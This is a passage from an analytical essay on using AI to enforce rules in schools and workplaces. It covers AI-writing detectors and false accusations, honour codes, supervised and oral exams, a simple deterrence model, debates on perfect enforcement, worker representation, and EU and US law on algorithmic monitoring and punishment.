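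Few students who use AI against the rules seem to get caught. In a Harvard Crimson survey of one graduating class, a third of students admitted using AI without permission, and 93% said it went undiscovered. Inside Higher Ed (2026) quotes these figures in an advert for a webinar sponsored by a proctoring company, which benefits from such numbers. If the chance of being caught is 7%, the penalty must be at least about 14 times the gain from cheating to satisfy pF ≥ g. A university could threaten expulsion, but then each false accusation would do far more harm.

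### What honest students do to protect themselves

The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) describes Leigh Burrell, a student in Houston who received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her grade because her professor believed a chatbot had written it. To guard against such accusations, some students record their screens for hours while they do homework.

Others change how they write. Techdirt (2026) describes a pupil whose essay scored 18% AI because it contained the word "devoid". Replacing it with "without" lowered the score to 0%, and the pupil spent an afternoon testing sentences one at a time. NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* quotes Brittany Carr, a Liberty University student who rewrote every passage a detector highlighted: "I'm writing just so that I don't flag those AI detectors". She later left the university. Das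 (2026), a high-school student, writes that he "dumbed down" a paper because he feared a false accusation.

These students were doing their own work, which is the purpose of the rule, but some of them wrote worse to get lower detector scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people will neglect what nobody measures, but here the measure also discouraged good writing directly. The students may be partly right about what raises detector scores. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores, but their analysis mixed human and AI text, so it doesn't prove that simpler words protect an honest writer.

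Nobody seems to have measured how many students simplify their prose, but many worry about being falsely accused. In a YouGov survey of 2,373 British students, 52% said this possibility caused them stress, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). Studiosity, a student support company, paid for the survey.

Records of the writing process can help an accused student. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) suggests using keystroke logs or video to support or clarify a detector's result. But this extends monitoring from the finished essay to the whole drafting process, and a student could still type out a chatbot's text from a phone, adding a few pauses and corrections to look as if they were composing it.

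### Honour codes and reminders

A university can ask students to be honest instead of monitoring them. EdCentral summarises two randomised studies by Zhao and colleagues of unsupervised psychology quizzes at a Chinese university. In the first, 54.2% of students cheated when their quiz booklet had no reminder about honesty, 31.8% when it described the honesty policy, and 22.6% when it gave real examples of students who had been punished.

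A few printed lines made large differences, but the most effective reminder worked at least partly as a threat. In the second study, every booklet mentioned the consequences of cheating. Also telling students that the quiz was a "trust exam" lowered the cheating rate only from 26.6% to 24.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The quizzes show that reminders can reduce cheating without surveillance, but not that trust was the reason.

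Asking students to sign an honesty declaration can backfire. In Cagala and colleagues' exam experiment, students who signed one cheated twice as much as the control group. The researchers think the declaration weakened the social norm against cheating, perhaps because it made cheating seem common. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019), also reports signs that some students resented the request. The wording may matter too. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Content Matters* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019), signing a moral statement made people more truthful, a neutral statement had no effect, and a neutral statement with a threat made them less truthful.

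Other classroom evidence points the opposite way. Fendler, Yates and Godbey, in *Proof that a simple positive approach can reduce student cheating*, found less copying in a class that signed an honour code than in a comparison class, though the classes may have differed in other ways. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of experiments in which oaths reduced dishonesty by 0.13 standard deviations on average, though they increased it in one experiment. An effect of that size would move a typical person to about the 55th percentile for honesty.

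One famous result has failed to replicate. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that people who had just recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled ten books, which suggested that they cheated less. In the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, a large group of researchers led by Verschuere and Meijer (2018) repeated the experiment. This time, the people who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference that could be due to chance.

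Promises also seem to be a weak deterrent to using a tool as useful as a chatbot. Every applicant in Isley and colleagues' study had to sign a statement that they had not received prohibited help, and from 2023 it covered generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI. The university did not screen essays for AI, so the statement was almost the only safeguard. Some applicants may have cheated less because they signed it, but the study had no comparison group that didn't sign.

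A rule must also be clear before people can cooperate with it. Rebekah Fitzsimmons, who chairs an AI advising committee at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that students there who break the rules on AI often don't know they have done anything wrong. Detectors and oaths would not solve that problem.

### Changing the task

Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, allowed take-home exams for the first time in 2026, after a shooting on campus. His class averaged 96 on the midterm, up from averages between the 60s and the 80s in earlier years, and many students gave the same oddly convoluted proof as ChatGPT. He concluded that the only explanation was "massive cheating" (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*). For teachers in his position, the obvious remedy is to return to supervised in-person exams.

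A supervised exam still involves monitoring, but it also changes the task. If students have only pen and paper, an invigilator needn't guess who wrote the answers and can concentrate on hidden phones and copying. Cagala and colleagues' experiment supports this kind of supervision, though they studied copying between neighbours, not AI use. Svrluga mentions calculators with hidden cameras, so even an exam room needs some checking.

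In some comparisons, remotely proctored exams looked about as honest as exams supervised in person. Weiner and Hurtz, cited by Bergmans and colleagues, found very similar scores online and on site among more than 14,000 test-takers. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* looked for suspicious grades in a Dutch economics programme and found no convincing sign that online proctoring led to more cheating than supervision in person. Both comparisons predate widespread use of chatbots, and neither can show that either kind of exam was free of cheating.

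Oral exams change the task further, because a student must explain an answer and respond to questions. A student could still memorise a chatbot's argument, but would have to understand it to defend it. Oral exams also take a lot of time. At 15 minutes each, 200 students would take 50 hours. Some teachers have proposed calling only a few students at random, but an opinion piece in Mare, Leiden University's newspaper, objects that this would catch very few cheaters. If a teacher calls five students from a class of 200, each has a 2.5% chance of being called, so the penalty would have to be at least 40 times the gain to deter a selfish student.

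Experiments that directly compare cheating in oral exams with cheating under remote proctoring or detectors are hard to find. *Generative AI in education*, a review of research, recommends redesigning assessment rather than relying on detection, but the case for this rests more on the weakness of detectors than on trials of the alternatives. Redesign has a clear advantage in principle, since students can't evade a check that requires them to do the work in front of someone. But it works by reducing opportunities to cheat, so it does little to make students honest.

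Supervised exams can't replace every assignment. A two-hour exam shows whether a student can reason under pressure, but not whether they can spend a month finding sources, changing their mind and rewriting a bad draft. If a university based all its grades on these exams, students would probably put less effort into those skills. If it keeps the long essay, it can ask students to talk through their sources and drafts, but it will still depend partly on their willingness to do the work themselves.

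## What follows for using AI to enforce rules?

AI enforcement usually leaves people free to break a rule and is meant to catch everyone who does, whereas a supervised exam makes cheating hard. Checking everyone has become very cheap. In the experiment on AI judges, GPT-4o graded 4,160 captions for $11.67, or about 0.3 cents each. At that price, an employer or school has little reason to check only a sample.

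Language models also let machines enforce rules that depend on meaning. A badge reader can record that a nurse used a soap dispenser, while a language model can judge whether an email is bullying or a call handler was patient, though it will sometimes be wrong.

Software can also impose the penalty itself, as Uber's did before language models were common. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data regulator fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without human involvement when its systems suspected fraud or customers rated the drivers badly. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the case covers 2018 to 2022 and that Uber will appeal. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 European drivers lost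 their accounts over low ratings in 2021. An AI agent with access to a payroll system or a school's disciplinary records could enforce a much wider range of rules.

### More compliance without more cooperation

A person follows a rule if m + pF ≥ g, where m is their own motivation to follow it, p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty, and g is the gain from breaking it. Cheap detection raises p, but when nobody checks, people follow the rule only if m is at least as large as g. Raising p does not increase the number of people who follow the rule unchecked.

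Suppose the gain from breaking a rule is 10 and the penalty is 40. Of 100 employees, 40 have an m of 12, 40 have an m of 5, and 20 have an m of 0. A supervisor catches one breach in 20, so the expected penalty is 2. An AI system catches half of all breaches, which raises the expected penalty to 20.

| | Follow the rule while monitored | Would follow it with nobody checking |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 40 | 40 |
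| AI, motivation unchanged | 100 | 40 |
| AI, everyone's motivation falls by 4 | 100 | 0 |

The employer's records would be the same in the last two rows. The difference would show only when staff did something the system doesn't cover, or when the software contract lapsed. Under the supervisor, the employer could at least tell from occasional breaches that many staff had no reason of their own to follow the rule, but it loses that evidence once everyone complies.

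The table assumes that the AI never accuses anyone wrongly. If it penalises people who kept the rule with probability q, they face an expected penalty of qF, so only the difference between p and q deters anyone:

m + (p − q)F ≥ g

Suppose an employee has no motivation of their own to keep a rule, and the monitoring system catches 30% of breaches. If the system makes no false accusations, the deterrent is 12 and the employee complies. If it also penalises 10% of people who kept the rule, the deterrent falls to 8 and the employee breaks it. False accusations therefore weaken enforcement as well as harming innocent people.

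Continuous checking makes this worse. If software checks workers 1,000 times a shift and falsely accuses them in 1 check out of 1,000, a worker who does nothing wrong still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once that shift. If any flag brings the same penalty, even a breach that the system is certain to catch raises the chance of a penalty only from 63% to 100%.

### What carries over from badges and loggers

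Much of the best evidence on monitoring comes from devices that record a simple fact, such as whether a nurse used a dispenser or how long a truck was moving. When AI only detects acts like these and a person responds, the incentives are much the same, so the findings should apply fairly well. Compliance should improve while someone acts on the data, but the habit is unlikely to last once monitoring stops, and some effort is likely to shift towards whatever the system misses.

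Much less of the evidence on older monitoring devices applies when AI judges quality or meaning. A nurse can't do much to game a badge reader, but people who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones in less time. The evidence on such uses of AI comes mostly from short experiments, tests of text detectors and reports from schools. AI might also do better than the older devices because it can monitor more of a job, leaving fewer unmonitored tasks where people can cut corners, but that needs to be tested in a trial.

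The evidence is thinnest where AI also decides on rewards and penalties. The experiments on AI managers used short tasks, so they can't show how staff would behave after several years under software that could discipline them.

Findings on accuracy also go out of date faster than findings on incentives. Detectors of AI writing improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, but people still respond to what a system measures and whether anyone acts on the results.

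### Should an organisation catch every breach?

Legal scholars were debating perfect enforcement before AI made it look practical. *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) opens with cameras that photograph cars running red lights and web crawlers that search for pirated music. These tools detect breaches, while other tools make them impossible, such as exam software that stops a student from opening another window.

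The first argument for catching every breach is that, if a rule protects people, each breach an enforcer lets pass may hurt someone. A post from Stanford CIS (2010), the university's Center for Internet and Society, asks whether people would decline to make murder impossible if they could. Near-complete detection also treats people more equally, because software can check everyone, while a supervisor who sees one breach in 20 tends to find them wherever he happens to look. And it leaves officials less room for favouritism or neglect, such as the growing list of "exempt days" that ruined the nurse attendance scheme in Udaipur.

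Hand-washing in hospitals is a good workplace test of this case because the rule is clear and the people at risk are patients. The badges recorded nearly every occasion, but staff still cleaned their hands on only about 55% of them. Near-perfect detection was far from perfect enforcement, which would have required managers to act on every miss. They should not have acted on all of them, because a nurse who runs to a patient in cardiac arrest without stopping at the dispenser has done the right thing.

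In schools, the case for perfect enforcement is strongest in supervised exams. Students who don't cheat lose out when others do, especially if the teacher grades on a curve. In an experiment by Cagala and colleagues, close monitoring eliminated copying between neighbours. The rule against copying has almost no justified exceptions, and the monitoring ends when the exam does.

One objection to enforcing rules with AI is that many rules assume some leniency. According to TeachPrivacy, Hawaii's transportation department once mounted speed cameras on vans and ticketed every driver who exceeded the limit by six miles an hour, which caused a public outcry. Part of the problem with sudden full enforcement is that it raises the average penalty. If a speeding fine is $100 and police catch one speeder in 100, each speeding trip costs a driver $1 on average. A camera that catches nine in ten raises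 that to $90. To keep deterrence the same, the government would have to cut the fine to about $1.11.

In the school case, a 13-year-old in Tennessee spent a night in a jail cell over an offensive joke to her friends. Without scanning software, an adult would probably have heard of the joke only if someone had thought it worth reporting. Instead, the software flagged it, and the adults treated it as a serious threat. Thomas (2024) argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its own law to the limit, though stronger reasons can override that duty. A school could reach a similar result more simply by rewriting its rules and penalties before it starts scanning.

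Another objection is that some rule-breaking is useful. According to the Stanford CIS post, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, worries that catching everyone could make bad rules harder to correct, discourage people from trying new things and give governments too much power over citizens. The first two concerns apply to Bernstein's phone factory, where workers broke the official assembly rules to work faster. Using cameras to enforce the official method at every bench would have made the factory less productive.

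People may also lose the chance to contest a bad rule. The Stanford CIS post cites legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's point that civil disobedience can't happen if the conduct is impossible. If a bus physically kept Rosa Parks from sitting at the front, she could never break the rule. Students in the Lawrence school district could sue partly because the district had seized specific pieces of art and journalism. If software had silently blocked flagged files from being saved, they would have had much less evidence to show a judge.

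Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, makes a related argument that people who can't do wrong have no chance to choose what is right. A school that makes its rules impossible to break can't learn which students would have kept them anyway, and it gives students no practice in choosing to follow them.

The objections apply more to punishing every breach than to detecting it. An organisation could record every instance of speeding, ignore the trivial ones, talk to drivers about the rest and fine only those who carry on. Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024), using traffic law as their example, also propose principles for "ideal" rather than perfect enforcement. AI could help by applying exceptions that a simple threshold can't, such as excusing a hard stop that avoided a collision, but someone has to decide on the exceptions. Guenther warns in *Perfect lawmaking and perfect legal compliance*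 that if AI is used to perfect both laws and compliance with them, the legal regulation of AI will come to depend on AI.

### Who sees the data, and who has a say

Employers can also choose who sees the results of monitoring. *Who's watching you?* (Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, 2025) asked 886 employees to imagine software that monitored their work. When their manager could see the data, people found the software more invasive, worried more about being evaluated and were less willing to accept it. This effect was weaker among people who strongly believed in transparency at work. Neither a good relationship with the manager nor support from a works council, an elected body that represents staff, reduced the negative reactions, even when the software made the job easier.

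These were reactions to an imagined workplace, so they may not predict how people would work. But the Indian garment factory offers some support. Efficiency on its trouser lines rose after workers got a screen showing their own figures, although they knew that no manager had downloaded the individual data. Private feedback may help people who already want to do well, but employers can't penalise misconduct they can't see, so it would not have stopped the restaurant servers from stealing.

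Another choice is whether staff have a say in monitoring. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 European workplaces, about 27% of which used data analytics to monitor employees' performance. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 3.6 percentage points more likely to do so than otherwise similar workplaces without one.

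Larger or better-run firms might be more likely to have both employee representation and monitoring. The researchers therefore used laws that give staff stronger rights to representation once a workplace reaches a certain size. Among workplaces within four employees of the threshold, representation was 4.6 percentage points more common above it, and the analysis again found that representation increased monitoring. That difference is small, so this check is less precise than the size of the survey suggests.

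Belloc and colleagues argue that worker representatives negotiate limits on how employers use the data, which makes staff resent monitoring less. They assume the lower resentment in their model. The survey recorded whether firms used monitoring, not how staff behaved under it, so the results show only that worker representation doesn't seem to block monitoring. Wolff and colleagues' results suggest that a works council's support for the software isn't enough to win staff over. A council that negotiated who could see the data might do more.

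Two smaller studies show what such negotiations can produce. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez ran a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturers, using a simulated algorithmic management system. Workers, managers and works council members agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* compares contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway, that were adopting AI-based tools. In both, worker representatives used established bargaining institutions to protect staff privacy. Neither study tested whether staff then cooperated more.

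### Review, appeal and graduated penalties

Human review is meant to catch an AI system's mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, a campaign group. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the survey suggests that many wrongful deactivations can be reversed when someone reviews them.

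The survey doesn't show that adding a reviewer makes workers more cooperative, and a reviewer may add little. The staff who reviewed exam recordings at Twente looked mainly at the moments Proctorio had highlighted, and the driver captain at Domino's had to write up every score below 85. To be useful, a reviewer needs time to look into a case and the authority to overrule the software. Someone who handles 100 alerts in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

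Another proposal is to start gently. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should try persuasion first, then warnings and fines, and keep severe penalties such as the loss of a licence for those who still refuse to comply. The possibility of a severe penalty makes people take the persuasion seriously. AI suits this approach in one respect, because easier detection lets an organisation notice a first lapse and respond with a friendly message. Amazon's van cameras work somewhat like this, but the company's safety update gives no crash rates that would show whether the approach helps.

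Graduated penalties can't fix a bad measure. The Chinese firm with the AI quota warned employees before fining them, but employees still submitted many pointless queries.

| Design feature | Evidence so far | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the reason for monitoring | Kala and Lyons' field experiment with freelancers | Output |
| Keeping data from managers | Wolff and colleagues' imagined scenarios | Attitudes |
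| Giving staff representation | Belloc and colleagues' survey | Use of monitoring |
| Consulting staff on the design | Milanez's simulation in three firms | The agreed design |
| Human review and appeal | Texas survey of platform workers | Reported deactivations |
| Feedback first, then graduated penalties | Mainly a proposal for machine monitoring | None |

Only the explanation has been tested in an experiment that measured people's work. The meta-analyses also link openness about monitoring to better attitudes, but provide little evidence that it improves performance.

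### What European and American law requires

| EU rule | Whom it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition, under the AI Act | Workplaces, schools and universities | 2 February 2025 |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | 2 December 2026, through national laws |
| High-risk duties, under the AI Act | Areas including employment and education | 2 December 2027 |

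The EU's AI Act forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The Act's prohibitions have been enforceable since February 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). In an EU school, the ban would apply to cameras like those that read students' expressions in Hangzhou.

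According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from written text without using biometric data, meaning data on people's bodies or behaviour such as their faces or voices. It also does not cover systems that detect fatigue. So a program that looks for despair in students' essays falls outside this ban, as does one that warns when a pilot is tired.

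The AI Act's broader duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight and record-keeping, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses in areas such as employment and education. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act, and Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus regulation has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer can install AI that scores its staff without meeting these duties, although data protection law still applies.

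The European Union's Platform Work Directive deals most directly with automated punishment. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Reviewers must have the authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data on them while they are neither working nor offering to work.

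A platform could still satisfy the rule on human decisions by having someone click "confirm" on whatever the software recommends. Here the employer would be complying without cooperating. The requirements on reviewers' training, authority and protection from dismissal make this harder, but how well they work will depend on inspections.

Many workers can't yet rely on these rights, because the directive works through national laws. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that 23 of the 27 EU countries missed the 2 December deadline and that unions fear some will weaken existing protections. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready. The fourth country to meet the deadline appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok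 és csomagszállítók védelmét*. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission urged countries to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively".

The directive also covers only platform work, so it doesn't protect most warehouse, office or restaurant staff. They can still rely on Europe's general data protection law, which bans purely automated decisions with major consequences unless certain exceptions apply. The Dutch regulator used that law against Uber.

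American rules on monitoring are mostly state laws that require disclosure. Besides the laws on warehouse quotas, a New York law in effect since 2022 requires private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as discipline or dismissal, and bans discriminatory uses. Neither law requires a person to make such decisions.

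### Which uses does the evidence support?

The evidence best supports AI that detects a single observable act closely tied to the rule's purpose, such as turning up for work, cleaning hands, moving a customer's drink to another bill or speeding. The organisation also has to keep running the system and responding to what it finds, whether with penalties or useful feedback. If it can't sustain this for as long as the rule matters, it should reconsider introducing the system.

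Even for these uses, organisations should measure the outcome they care about, such as infections, crashes or sales, because people may shift effort to or from things the system doesn't record. A haulage firm that installs AI cameras to stop speeding should also find out whether its drivers have started skipping breaks.

The evidence is much weaker for scoring broad qualities such as hospitality, attention or skilled work. Staff can say enough polite phrases to satisfy a count without being kind, and the salespeople, garment workers and picture transcribers who did worse under monitoring were mostly those doing the harder work or those who had been performing best. AI may eventually judge this kind of work well enough to justify scoring it. Until a trial shows that, an employer would do better to use the AI's assessments as private feedback than to base pay or discipline on them. The case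 for counting how often staff use AI is even weaker.

The evidence doesn't support automatic penalties for uncertain accusations. An AI detector's score may be a good reason to ask a student about an essay, but it doesn't prove that the student broke a rule. The same applies to a worker's unexplained idle time. A person should ask what happened before anyone decides on a penalty.

Software that looks for students in danger falls between these groups. It detects some real emergencies, but most alerts may be false, and nobody has shown whether it reduces suicides or makes students less willing to ask for help. A district that uses it could reduce the likely harm by sending alerts to counsellors instead of the police when there is time, and by not using the alerts to punish minor rule-breaking.
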